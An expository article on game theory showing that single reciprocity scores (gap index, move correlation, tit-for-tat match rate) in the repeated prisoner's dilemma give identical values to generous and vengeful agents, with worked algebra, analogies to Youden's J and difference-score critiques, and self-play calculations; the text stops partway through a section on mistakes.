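# Why a single reciprocity score cannot tell rewarding kindness from retaliating against unkindness

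## Reciprocity in repeated games and the single numbers used to summarise it

Reciprocity means treating others according to how they have treated you. Positive reciprocity is treating a partner better because the partner was kind, and negative reciprocity is treating a partner worse because the partner was unkind. Economists, biologists and psychologists study both with simple repeated games in which each player can help the other or decline to. More recently, researchers have had language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, play the same games, partly because companies have begun to let these models negotiate and buy things for people.

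Researchers often summarise behaviour in a repeated game with one reciprocity score, which can hide whether an agent mainly rewards kindness or retaliates against unkindness. Suppose two agents, a rewarder and a retaliator, each help their partner 50% of the time when the partner has been neither kind nor unkind. The rewarder helps 95% of the time after the partner has helped and 45% of the time after the partner has refused. The retaliator helps 55% of the time after help and 5% of the time after a refusal. The most common score subtracts the rate after refusal from the rate after help, so both agents get 0.50. Yet kindness raises the rewarder's rate of helping by 45 percentage points and unkindness lowers it by only 5, while kindness raises the retaliator's rate by only 5 points and unkindness lowers it by 45.

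### The game and its standard strategies

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose, without talking to each other, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Cooperating helps the partner but lowers the player's own score, and defecting withholds that help. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the following points in the computer tournaments that made the repeated game famous. The agent's points come first in each cell.

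| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs matters more than the particular numbers. Whatever the partner does, defecting earns more in that round (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The standard definition also requires steady cooperation to earn more than taking turns exploiting each other, which holds here because alternating between 5 and 0 averages 2.5. Evolutionary theorists often use a simpler version, the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff so that the other player gains a larger amount, and a defector does nothing. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) uses this version.

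A selfish player has no reason to cooperate if the game is played only once. In theory, the same is true if the number of rounds is fixed and known. Both players should defect in the last round whatever happened before, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the first. Nowak and Sigmund (1988) set out this argument in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, along with the standard way to avoid it, which is to leave the number of rounds open. If there is always some chance of another round, players may learn that cooperation is in their interest. With the payoffs above, and a partner who starts with C and then copies the player's last move, always cooperating earns more than always defecting when the chance of another round is greater than one half.

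A handful of strategies turn up in nearly every study:

- **Always-cooperate** plays C in every round, whatever the partner does.
- **Always-defect** plays D in every round.
- **Tit-for-tat** opens with C and from then on repeats the partner's last move. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to Axelrod's tournaments, and it did best.
- **Generous tit-for-tat** does the same but lets some defections pass.
- **Grim trigger** plays C until the partner's first defection, then D for the rest of the game.
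- **Win-stay-lose-shift** repeats its own last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

Sources differ on how often generous tit-for-tat should forgive a defection. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, programs it to forgive 10% of defections. The evolutionary biology text *Frozen Evolution* gives 30% and traces the strategy to work by Nowak and Sigmund in 1992.

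### Two response rates

Tit-for-tat has a well-known weakness. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by mistake, the other copies the defection, the first copies that in turn, and the pair is stuck trading D for C. With Axelrod's points each of them now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. Nowak and Sigmund thought that such mistakes were unlikely in a computer tournament but bound to happen among real animals, where an answer to the other's last move is only a greater or lesser readiness to cooperate. So they proposed describing a player by probabilities. Their strategies have three numbers: the chance of cooperating in the opening round, and then

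- $p$, the probability of cooperating when the partner cooperated in the round before, also written P(C|C), and
- $q$, the probability of cooperating when the partner defected in the round before, also written P(C|D) and often called forgiveness.

The notation seems to be slightly older than the name. The 1988 working paper already contains the full triple, and Nowak and Sigmund call these rules "reactive strategies" in *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1990). *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990) analyses the whole class for the infinitely repeated game. A reactive strategy depends only on the partner's last move, so $p$ and $q$ describe it completely after the opening round.

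Tit-for-tat is the pair (1, 0) in this notation, always-cooperate is (1, 1), always-defect is (0, 0), and Affonso's generous tit-for-tat is (1, 0.1). Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift have no such pair. A grim player's response to a cooperative move depends on whether the partner has ever defected, and a win-stay-lose-shift player's response depends on its own last move as well as the partner's. One can still count how often such a player cooperates after C and after D, but the two rates will depend on its partner.

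Nowak and Sigmund pointed out an ambiguity that the measure still has. A $p$ of 0.95 may describe a player who deliberately defects one time in twenty, or one who always means to cooperate but slips one time in twenty. The rates only measure how players behave, so other evidence is needed to determine why they behave that way.

### Three scores from one transcript

Here is a ten-round game, invented for the arithmetic.

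| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | D | C | C |
| Agent | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |

Scoring starts in round 2 because the agent had nothing to respond to in round 1, and the partner's move in round 10 isn't counted because no response follows it. That leaves nine responses. Five followed a cooperative move (rounds 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10), and the agent cooperated every time. Four followed a defection (rounds 4, 6, 8 and 9), and the agent cooperated twice and defected twice. If $n_{XY}$ is the number of times the agent responded to the partner's move X with move Y, where each move is C (cooperate) or D (defect), then $n_{CC}=5$, $n_{CD}=0$, $n_{DC}=2$ and $n_{DD}=2$.

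**The gap index** is the difference between the two response rates:

$$r = p - q = \frac{n_{CC}}{n_{CC}+n_{CD}} - \frac{n_{DC}}{n_{DC}+n_{DD}} = \frac{5}{5} - \frac{2}{4} = 0.50$$

This score runs from 1 for tit-for-tat to −1 for a player who does the opposite. Affonso, who tested 25 language models, calls it the "reciprocity index". Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it "responsiveness" and describe it as the degree to which a player treats cooperators better than defectors.

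**The move-following correlation** is the ordinary correlation between the partner's last move and the agent's present move, with C coded as 1 and D as 0:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{CC}\,n_{DD} - n_{CD}\,n_{DC}}{\sqrt{(n_{CC}+n_{CD})(n_{DC}+n_{DD})(n_{CC}+n_{DC})(n_{CD}+n_{DD})}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{280}} \approx 0.60$$

**The tit-for-tat match rate** is the share of responses in which the agent did what tit-for-tat would have done:

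$$m = \frac{n_{CC}+n_{DD}}{N-1} = \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.78$$

where $N$ is the number of rounds. (Someone who also counted round 1, where this agent opened with C just as tit-for-tat does, would get 8 out of 10.)

The same nine responses therefore yield 0.50, 0.60 or 0.78 depending on the formula, so scores from different studies cannot be meaningfully compared without knowing which formula each used. Ten rounds is also very little data. The forgiveness rate here is 2 out of 4, and its 95% Wilson interval (a standard margin of error for proportions, which Affonso also uses) runs from 0.15 to 0.85.

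### Who uses which

Researchers use correlations mainly in studies of people, where the game is usually a public goods game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each participant decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. In a design that Fischbacher and colleagues introduced in 2001, each participant also fills in a schedule stating what they would give if the others gave 0 on average, if the others gave 1, and so on. The researcher then computes Spearman's rank correlation between the participant's entries and the others' contributions. This correlation compares the rank order of the values in the two lists rather than their sizes.

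In *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game*, the schedule runs from 0 to 20, and a participant counts as a conditional cooperator if the correlation is positive and significant at the 1% level. With 21 entries, the coefficient must be a little above 0.5 to qualify. Of 96 participants, 51 were conditional cooperators, 20 were free riders who gave almost nothing whatever the others did, and 25 were neither. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* uses the same test as one of two ways to qualify as a conditional cooperator. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* also classifies people by a strong positive correlation. It found that 63% were conditional cooperators when the task was to pay into a pot and 52% when it was to refrain from taking out of one, although the incentives were formally the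 same.

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, collected 17 replications of the 2001 design and found that researchers had not always applied the same sorting criteria. After reclassifying more than 7,000 individual observations under a refined scheme, they still found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern, free riding was frequent and unconditional generosity was very rare. This supports the broad category, but it doesn't help separate rewarding kindness from retaliating against unkindness, because a rank correlation contains no information about level. Someone whose contributions climb from 0 to 5 tokens as the others give more gets the same coefficient as someone whose contributions climb from 15 to 20 in the same steps.

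Some experimenters keep the level as well as the gap. *Cooperation in the face of disaster* fits a straight line to each participant's contributions, plotted against what the others had given just before. The slope is taken to measure responsiveness, and the intercept to measure willingness to contribute when the others give nothing. With moves coded 0 and 1, the slope and intercept are exactly $p-q$ and $q$, so reporting the gap index alone discards the intercept. Eichenseer and Moser (2023), in *Conditional cooperation*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after the other, and they classify people into types by how they respond to both cooperation and defection.

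The match rate appears in work on language models. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had three models play 100-round games against opponents who cooperated at random with a set probability, and they profiled each model on five traits. One trait, "emulative", is the number of times the player copied the opponent's previous move divided by $N-1$, which is the match rate exactly. Molnar and colleagues define a long-run version and call it "reciprocity". For a reactive agent it comes to

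$$m = p\,c' + (1-q)(1-c')$$

where $c'$ is the share of rounds in which the partner cooperates.

That formula includes the partner's behaviour, which is a problem for a measure of the agent. Always-cooperate makes the same move whatever its partner does, yet it would match tit-for-tat in 5 of 9 responses against the partner in the transcript, and in 90% of responses against a partner who cooperates 90% of the time. A high match rate may therefore mean only that both sides were cooperating.

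None of these studies relies on a single score alone. Fontana and colleagues measure "forgiving" and "retaliatory" as traits separate from "emulative", and also estimate how well each game history fits a set of classic strategies. Affonso sorts the models by both response rates, and Molnar and colleagues track niceness and overall cooperation alongside their two reciprocity measures. The problem would arise if someone reported only the reciprocity score in a leaderboard or a safety summary.

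### The case for one number

There are decent reasons to want one anyway. The most basic thing to ask about a supposedly reciprocal agent is whether it responds to its partner at all, and the gap index answers that directly. Always-cooperate, always-defect and a player who tosses a coin all get 0. It may look odd that a saint and a scoundrel share a score, but a defender of the index would say that this is as it should be, since neither of them is reciprocating. (The match rate fails this test, as the always-cooperate example shows, and the correlation has no value at all for an agent that never varies its move.)

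For reactive agents the index also has an exact meaning. An agent that cooperates with probability $p$ after C and $q$ after D will, in the long run, cooperate in a share of rounds equal to

$$c = p\,c' + q\,(1-c') = q + r\,c'$$

If the partner's cooperation rate rises by 10 percentage points, the agent's rises by $10r$ points. The rewarder and the retaliator from the opening example both have an index of 0.50, so each changes its own cooperation rate by half of any change in its partner's. The index fully describes this responsiveness, but it does not show how often each agent cooperates. With a partner who cooperates half the time, the rewarder cooperates in 70% of rounds and the retaliator in 30%.

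People comparing many agents want to rank them, and a ranking needs a single scale, preferably one that doesn't change with the population. Molnar and colleagues make this point against an earlier proposal by Singer-Clark, who scored the morality of strategies from how they treated one another in a given population, so that a player's score depended on the other players. The gap index of a reactive agent is the same against every partner. For measures that do vary with the partner, such as the match rate, Molnar and colleagues take the average over all possible reactive opponents, each equally likely. This gives a fixed number for every pair of $p$ and $q$, but an agent's actual partners may not be distributed uniformly over all possible strategies.

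There is also some evidence that coarse summaries like these carry over from one situation to another. Eichenseer and Moser had the same people play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. People classed as conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma matched others' contributions in the public goods game significantly more closely than the other types did. The prisoner's dilemma predicted selfish behaviour in the public goods game less well. These results support using a compact label, but they are weaker support for a single number, because the labels came from two responses.

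The most principled precedent comes from economic theory. In *A theory of sequential reciprocity* (2004), Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger give each player a utility that adds a reciprocity term to the player's own material payoff. With one partner it has the form

$$\text{utility} = \text{own payoff} + Y \times (\text{my kindness to you}) \times (\text{your kindness to me, as I believe it to be})$$

Kindness can be positive or negative. The product grows when I am kind to you and believe that you have been kind to me, and also when I am unkind to you and believe that you have been unkind to me, because both kindness factors are then negative. The same sensitivity, $Y$, applies in both cases, so a believed kindness of +2 gives me exactly as strong an incentive to be generous as a believed kindness of −2 gives me to do harm. Falk and Fischbacher, in *A theory of reciprocity* (2006), define kindness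 differently, by comparing the two players' payoffs and allowing for whether the outcome was intended, but they too give each player one reciprocity parameter for both rewarding and punishing.

The theory's use of a single reciprocity parameter, $Y$, does not justify using a single score in the test. A single $Y$ is an assumption about motives, that whoever is quick to reward is equally quick to punish, and experiments can contradict it. It also depends on a zero point that the theory supplies in advance. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger count a player as neither kind nor unkind when the other receives a payoff midway between the most and the least that the player could reasonably have given. A higher payoff counts as kind and a lower one as unkind. The gap index has no such zero point. It measures the distance between an agent's conduct after help and its conduct after a refusal, but does not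 show where between the two its conduct would fall with a partner who had done neither.

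## Algebra: how opposite agents get identical scores

If we change every C to D and every D to C in the ten-round transcript, for both players, the agent goes from cooperating in seven of its nine responses to cooperating in two. The gap index stays at 0.50, the correlation at about 0.60 and the match rate at 0.78. The formulas only compare the agent's moves with its partner's, and nothing in them identifies C as the move that helps.

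### Swapping the labels

The swap exchanges the counts $n_{CC}$ and $n_{DD}$, and also $n_{CD}$ and $n_{DC}$. The match rate depends on the sum $n_{CC} + n_{DD}$, so it stays the same. The correlation also stays the same, because the swap leaves its numerator, $n_{CC}n_{DD} - n_{CD}n_{DC}$, unchanged and only reorders the four sums multiplied under the root in its denominator.

The algebra for the gap index takes one more step, which is easiest to follow with probabilities. A reactive agent $(p, q)$ has rates $(p^*, q^*)$ after the swap.

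1. "Cooperates after cooperation" now describes what used to be "defects after defection". The agent did that with probability $1-q$, so $p^* = 1-q$.
2. "Cooperates after defection" now describes what used to be "defects after cooperation". The agent did that with probability $1-p$, so $q^* = 1-p$.
3. Subtracting gives $p^* - q^* = (1-q) - (1-p) = p - q$.

Every reactive agent $(p, q)$ therefore has the same gap index as $(1-q, 1-p)$. Two such agents form a mirror pair, and each is the other's mirror image. The rewarder and the retaliator from the opening example, (0.95, 0.45) and (0.55, 0.05), are a mirror pair. Tit-for-tat is its own mirror image, as is any other agent with $p + q = 1$.

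This works only if both players' moves swap labels. If only the agent's moves do, $(p, q)$ becomes $(1-p, 1-q)$ and the index changes sign. Tit-for-tat then becomes the strategy that Molnar and colleagues call the Bully, which defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors.

The symmetry also holds for players who remember any fixed number of past rounds. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024) define the same swap for these players in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*. They describe a repeated game by its transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from each recent history of play to each possible next one. They prove that applying the swap to both players' strategies only reverses the order of the matrix's rows and columns. The probabilities themselves don't change, so mutual defection now occurs as often as mutual cooperation did before.

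Molnar and colleagues also found this symmetry when they plotted their measures over all values of $p$ and $q$. Every measure except the players' game scores showed one or more symmetries. They explain that cooperation and defection carry no weights until someone calculates the scores. C is the helpful move only because of the payoffs, which a reciprocity score computed from the moves alone doesn't use.

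### A worked pair

The arithmetic is easier with a more extreme pair than the rewarder and the retaliator. Let G be the agent (1, 0.5), which always returns cooperation and forgives half of all defections. Let V be the agent (0.5, 0), which returns half of its partner's cooperation and never forgives a defection. G stands for "generous" and V for "vengeful", though the two rates alone don't justify either name. The mirror image of G is $(1-0.5,\ 1-1) = (0.5, 0)$, which is V, and both have a gap index of 0.5.

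Suppose each of them makes 100 responses to a partner who cooperates half the time. On average their responses will divide as follows.

| Response | G | V |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after cooperation | 50 | 25 |
| Defects after cooperation | 0 | 25 |
| Cooperates after defection | 25 | 0 |
| Defects after defection | 25 | 50 |

The correlation for G is

$$\phi = \frac{50 \times 25 - 0 \times 25}{\sqrt{50 \times 50 \times 75 \times 25}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.577$$

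and for V the numerator is $25 \times 50 - 25 \times 0$, with the same four numbers under the root, so it is 0.577 again. Each agent does what tit-for-tat would have done in 75 responses out of 100, which makes the match rate 0.75 for both. But G cooperates in 75% of rounds and V in 25%.

These two are as far apart as agents with an index of 0.5 can be, because $q$ can't fall below 0, and if it rose above 0.5, $p$ would have to exceed 1. More generally, an agent with a positive index $r$ may cooperate with this partner in any share of rounds from $r/2$ to $1 - r/2$. An index of 0.1 allows anything from 5% to 95%, an index of 0.9 only 45% to 55%, and an index of 1 only tit-for-tat. So the ambiguity is worst for weakly responsive agents and disappears for perfectly responsive ones.

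Across reactive strategies, Molnar and colleagues found a correlation of exactly zero between the gap index and the average rate of cooperation.

### What the partner's moves do to the scores

The two agents in a mirror pair have the same gap index whatever the partner does. The algebra doesn't guarantee that they get the same correlation or match rate against the same partner, because swapping the labels also changes the partner. A partner who cooperated in 80% of rounds becomes one who cooperates in 20%, so G's correlation and match rate against the 80% partner equal V's against the 20% partner.

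For the match rate, the difference between an agent and its mirror image is easy to work out. With $c'$ again standing for the partner's share of cooperation,

$$\big[p\,c' + (1-q)(1-c')\big] - \big[(1-q)\,c' + p\,(1-c')\big] = (p+q-1)(2c'-1)$$

This is zero if the partner cooperates exactly half the time, or if the agent is its own mirror image, and otherwise not. The correlation for a reactive agent can be written as

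$$\phi = r\sqrt{\frac{c'(1-c')}{c\,(1-c)}}$$

where $c$ is the agent's own share of cooperation. The condition for equality is the same, apart from agents with $r = 0$, whose correlation is zero against any partner as long as both players vary their moves. The following table gives the results for G and V.

| Partner cooperates in | Cooperation rate, G / V | Gap index, G / V | Correlation, G / V | Match rate, G / V |
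|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of rounds | 60% / 10% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.41 / 0.67 | 0.6 / 0.9 |
| 50% of rounds | 75% / 25% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 80% of rounds | 90% / 40% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.67 / 0.41 | 0.9 / 0.6 |

When both agents are tested against a mostly hostile pool, V looks much more like tit-for-tat than G does. With a mostly friendly pool the order reverses, although neither agent has changed its rule. Against a partner who always defects, the match rate is $1-q$, so an agent can get a perfect score without ever returning a kindness.

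These figures hold for partners with any finite memory, not only for those who cooperate at random. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) shows that a reactive player's long-run move frequencies stay the same if its opponent is replaced by one who ignores the history but makes each move as often as the original opponent did. The partner's overall rate of cooperation is therefore the only part of its behaviour that affects how often a reactive agent cooperates in the long run.

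But that rate may depend on the agent if the partner responds to the agent's moves. Tit-for-tat is a particularly bad test partner here, though an obvious choice. G and tit-for-tat settle into cooperating in every round, while V and tit-for-tat settle into defecting in every round. Both agents then have a match rate of 1, and the correlation is undefined for both because neither side varies its moves. The match rates are equal, even though the partner's moves are far from balanced, because tit-for-tat is its own mirror image. Swapping cooperation and defection therefore turns the game with G into the game with V. Any reactive partner with $p + q = 1$ will also give the two members of a mirror pair the same match rate.

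Averaging over many opponents, as Molnar and colleagues do, removes the effect of a hostile or friendly pool but makes the match rate redundant. In their calculations, the opponents' average cooperation rate is close to one half whichever strategy they face, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 across strategies. At exactly one half, the match rate reduces to $(1+r)/2$, which is the gap index on a different scale. They found a correlation of 0.9999 between the two, so an evaluator who reports both scores from a balanced test as separate evidence is counting the same evidence twice.

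The partner's cooperation rate doesn't change the expected value of the gap index, but it does change the margin of error. With 100 responses to a partner who cooperates 80% of the time, the evaluator has about 20 responses from which to estimate $q$, the only uncertain rate for G, so the standard error of the index is about 0.11. For V, the uncertain rate is $p$, estimated from about 80 responses, so the standard error is about 0.06. If the partner never defects, the evaluator cannot estimate $q$ at all.

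### Reward and retaliation need a baseline

So far the argument shows that a generous agent and a harsh one can share a score. It doesn't yet show that one of them rewards and the other retaliates. Both words imply a comparison with what the agent does otherwise. Let $b$ be how often the agent cooperates when the partner has been neither kind nor unkind. Adding and subtracting $b$ splits the gap index in two:

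$$r = p - q = (p - b) + (b - q)$$

The reward component, $p - b$, is how far kindness raises cooperation above the baseline, and the retaliation component, $b - q$, is how far unkindness lowers cooperation below it. The index is the sum of the two, so different combinations of reward and retaliation can produce the same score.

This also explains why mirror pairs get equal scores. Swapping the labels turns a baseline of $b$ into $1-b$, so the mirrored agent's reward component is $(1-q) - (1-b) = b - q$, which was the original agent's retaliation component. Likewise, the original agent's reward component becomes the mirrored agent's retaliation component. The gap index adds the two components with equal weight, so exchanging them doesn't change it.

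The values of $p$ and $q$ place no restriction on $b$. Here are the two components for G and V with three possible baselines.

| Baseline | G: reward | G: retaliation | V: reward | V: retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $b = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

With a baseline of 0.5, the letters G and V match the agents' behavior. G only rewards, because it treats kind partners better than neutral ones and unkind partners exactly the same as neutral ones. V only retaliates, because it treats unkind partners worse than neutral ones and kind partners the same as neutral ones.

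Now suppose that G, the "generous" agent, cooperates with every neutral partner. Kindness can't raise its cooperation any further, so the whole gap comes from withdrawing help after a defection, which means G only retaliates. Suppose instead that V, the "vengeful" agent, never helps a neutral partner. Unkindness can't lower its cooperation any further, so V only rewards, by helping those who have been kind to it. Neither assumption changes the agent's $p$ and $q$.

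Baselines between these values split the gap into a reward component and a retaliation component. As G's baseline rises from 0.5 to 1, its reward component falls from 0.5 to 0 and its retaliation component rises by the same amount. The negative entries in the table occur when the baseline lies outside the range from $q$ to $p$. A G with a baseline of 0 would cooperate with half of the partners who had just defected but with no neutral partners. That would be strange, since even mistreatment would make the agent more helpful, but the algebra doesn't exclude it.

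The baseline $b$ also matters in practice if an agent often meets partners who have not yet helped or harmed anyone, because $b$ is how often it cooperates with them. A G with a baseline of 0.5 would help half of these partners, and a G with a baseline of 1 would help all of them. An evaluator who knew $p$ and $q$ exactly still couldn't tell which to expect.

We need some other observation to estimate $b$. A player's opening move comes before the partner has done anything, but it is a doubtful guide to how the player treats a partner who has been neither kind nor unkind, because players may open with C in the hope of starting a run of cooperation. If we used the opening move anyway, tit-for-tat would be a pure retaliator, because it opens with C and its whole index of 1 would be retaliation. A version that opened with D would be a pure rewarder with the same $p$ and $q$.

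### The same problem in medicine and psychology

Medical statisticians use an index with exactly this structure. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two of them really differed. His index, known as $J$, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Since one minus the specificity is the rate of false alarms,

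$$J = P(\text{positive} \mid \text{disease}) - P(\text{positive} \mid \text{no disease})$$

This is the gap index with disease in place of the partner's cooperation and a positive test result in place of the agent's cooperation. The disease's prevalence, the share of people who have it, corresponds to $c'$. The match rate corresponds to the test's accuracy, the share of all people it classifies correctly.

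The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* gives an example that happens to be a mirror pair. One test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the other has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, and $J$ is 0.6 for both. In the notation used for agents, the tests are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1).

Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, the sensitive test misses 10 cases and raises 270 false alarms, while the specific test misses 30 cases and raises 90 false alarms. The sensitive test thus finds 20 more cases but raises 180 more false alarms, so the two tests are equally good only if missing a case is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. Smits (2010) makes the general point in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that anyone who sets a test's threshold by $J$ implicitly accepts a judgment of how bad one error is relative to the other. That judgment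 depends on the prevalence of the disease, and Smits doubts that it represents what the decision maker actually prefers.

The same calculation works for G and V. G departs from tit-for-tat only by forgiving defections, and V only by leaving kindnesses unreturned. Against a partner who cooperates 80% of the time, G forgives a defection in 10% of rounds and V leaves a kindness unreturned in 40%. Judging the two agents equally close to tit-for-tat, in line with their gap indices, would mean counting a forgiven defection as four times as serious as an unreturned kindness. Against a partner who cooperates 20% of the time, it would mean counting it as only a quarter as serious. Either weighting is hard to justify, and switching between them according to the partner's cooperation rate is even harder.

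If anything, the index is easier to defend in medicine, where false alarms and missed cases are both mistakes that a perfect test would avoid. It is much less clear that forgiving a defection is a mistake, because a single accidental defection can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns retaliating against each other.

Psychologists and organisational researchers have argued over a broader version of the problem, the use of difference scores. They often subtract one measurement from another, such as what a job offers from what an employee wants, and treat the result as a measure in its own right. Jeffrey Edwards is a persistent critic of the practice. His *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores* (1994) replies to Tisak and Smith, who had argued that a difference captures something distinct from its components. Edwards answers that a difference is calculated from its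 two components, so it can't add any information to what they provide when taken together.

A difference score usually contains less information than its two components. In *Ten Difference Score Myths*, Edwards (2001) draws lines that each connect all the pairs of values with the same difference. Moving along a line raises or lowers both components without changing the score, so a difference of zero may mean that both are high or both are low. On a plot of $p$ against $q$, the agents with a gap index of 0.5 lie on one of these lines, with G at one end and V at the other.

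Some researchers have tried to fix the problem with difference scores by sorting people into groups by the size of the difference. Edwards thinks this makes matters worse, because it keeps the difference score and throws away further detail. Labelling every agent with an index above 0.4 "reciprocal" would have the same flaw.

Edwards has a second objection, which concerns prediction. A researcher who uses $X - Y$ to predict some outcome is assuming that $X$ and $Y$ have effects of equal size and opposite sign. His 1994 article gives a way to check this, which is to let each component have its own coefficient and see whether the two coefficients really are equal and opposite. The check is easy to carry out for reactive agents, because the coefficients follow from the algebra. Against a partner who cooperates half the time,

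$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}q \qquad\text{and}\qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}q$$

The match rate $m$ passes, so the gap index is a good predictor of how often an agent will copy this partner. The cooperation rate $c$ fails because both of its coefficients are positive. Predicting how often the agent will help requires the sum of the two rates, but the index gives their difference.

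Edwards reports that dropping such assumptions made a considerable difference with real data. In one set of analyses, giving the actual and desired features of a job separate coefficients nearly tripled the variance explained in job satisfaction, on average. Some of that increase is automatic because a less restricted equation can never fit the same data worse, so Edwards recommends a significance test before rejecting the simpler equation.

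His 2001 article gives a more telling case. Many studies had measured the difference between employees' experiences and their expectations, and found that employees were more satisfied when their experiences compared well. When later studies entered the two measurements separately, they found that satisfaction depended on experiences, whatever people had expected. A similar error would be easy to make with agents. If those with a high gap index had contented partners, the cause might be a high $p$, with $q$ contributing nothing.

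In *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, Williams and Zimmerman defend the use of differences between a person's scores before and after a treatment. They argue that the common belief that such differences are inherently unreliable rests on misleading assumptions about the values in the standard equations, and that they can be more useful than researchers suppose. They may well be right, but their argument concerns measurement error. G and V have the same index even if an evaluator knows all four of their rates exactly, so measuring the difference more reliably would only establish more firmly that their scores are equal. Edwards also treats reliability as a separate matter and says that difference scores have other faults even when they are reliable.

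### When one score is enough

A single score is enough to compare agents that all cooperate equally often with the same partner. To see why, start from $c = q + r\,c'$ and solve for the two rates:

$$q = c - r\,c' \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = c + r\,(1-c')$$

If $c$ and $c'$ are the same for every agent, an agent with a higher index always has both a higher $p$ and a lower $q$. A mirror pair like G and V is then impossible, because the two cooperate at different rates.

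Where the level of cooperation varies, reporting it beside the score does the same job. An index of 0.5, a partner who cooperates half the time and an agent who cooperates in 75% of rounds give $q = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ and $p = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1$, which is G. Changing only the agent's cooperation rate to 25% gives V. The formulas also hold exactly for a finite transcript, provided that both cooperation rates come from the same responses as the index. In the ten-round game the partner had cooperated before five of the nine responses and the agent cooperated in seven of them, so

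$$q = \tfrac{7}{9} - \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{5}{9} = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \tfrac{7}{9} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{4}{9} = 1$$

The match rate can replace the index here. If the partner has both cooperated and defected, we can calculate $p$ and $q$ from the match rate and the two players' cooperation rates. We can also use the correlation in place of the match rate if the agent has both cooperated and defected too.

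This recovers only the pair $(p, q)$. An evaluator who knows the level of cooperation can tell G from V, but whether G is rewarding kind partners or retaliating against unkind ones still depends on $b$.

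## Theory and simulation: what equal scores hide about payoffs

We can compare what partners earn with two agents that have the same gap index without knowing either agent's baseline $b$, even though we need $b$ to tell whether an agent rewards or retaliates. In a long game, a reactive agent's $p$ and $q$ and its partner's rate of cooperation determine how often each side helps, and therefore what the partner earns.

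### Two copies of one agent

The simplest partner to study is a copy of the agent itself, a setting that researchers call self-play. It matters because the players who use a common strategy mostly meet each other. A reactive agent cooperates in the long run at the rate $c = q + r\,c'$, and a copy cooperates just as often, so $c' = c$. Solving for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{q}{1-r}$$

This is 0.5/0.5, or 100%, for G, the agent (1, 0.5), and 0/0.5, or 0%, for V, the agent (0.5, 0). The gap is almost as wide for the milder pair from the opening example, where two rewarders cooperate in 90% of rounds and two retaliators in 10%.

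In self-play, agents with the same high index can cooperate at any long-run rate from 0% to 100%. With an index of 0.9, two (1, 0.1) agents always cooperate in the long run, while two (0.9, 0) agents never do. The full range is possible for any index from 0 up to but not including 1, because $q$ can take any value from 0 to $1-r$ and the formula divides $q$ by $1-r$. A negative index narrows the range. At −0.5, self-play cooperation must lie between a third and two thirds. At exactly 1 the formula becomes 0/0, because the cooperation rate of two tit-for-tat players depends on their opening moves.

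The index does determine how quickly a pair approaches its long-run cooperation rate, because each round multiplies the distance from that rate by $r$. If two V's open with C, their chance of cooperating is 1 in the first round, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If two G's open with D, their chance of defecting shrinks in the same way. A short test can therefore be misleading when the index is high. Two (0.9, 0) agents that open with C will cooperate in about 65% of their moves in a ten-round game, although their long-run cooperation rate is zero.

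### Mistakes and recovery

Suppose now that every player makes the opposite of its intended move 5% of the time. An agent that means to cooperate with probability $p$ will actually do so with probability $0.95p + 0.05(1-p)$, which is $0.05 + 0.9p$, and the same goes for $q$. G becomes (0.95, 0.5) and V becomes (0.5, 0.05). Their indices are still equal, at 0.45. Tit-for-tat becomes (0.95, 0.05), with an index of 0.9. In self-play the three agents cooperate at the rates

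$$\text{G: } \frac{0.5}{0.55} \approx 91\% \qquad \text{V: } \frac{0.05}{0.55} \approx 9\% \qquad \text{tit-for-tat: } \frac{0.05}{0.10} = 50\%$$

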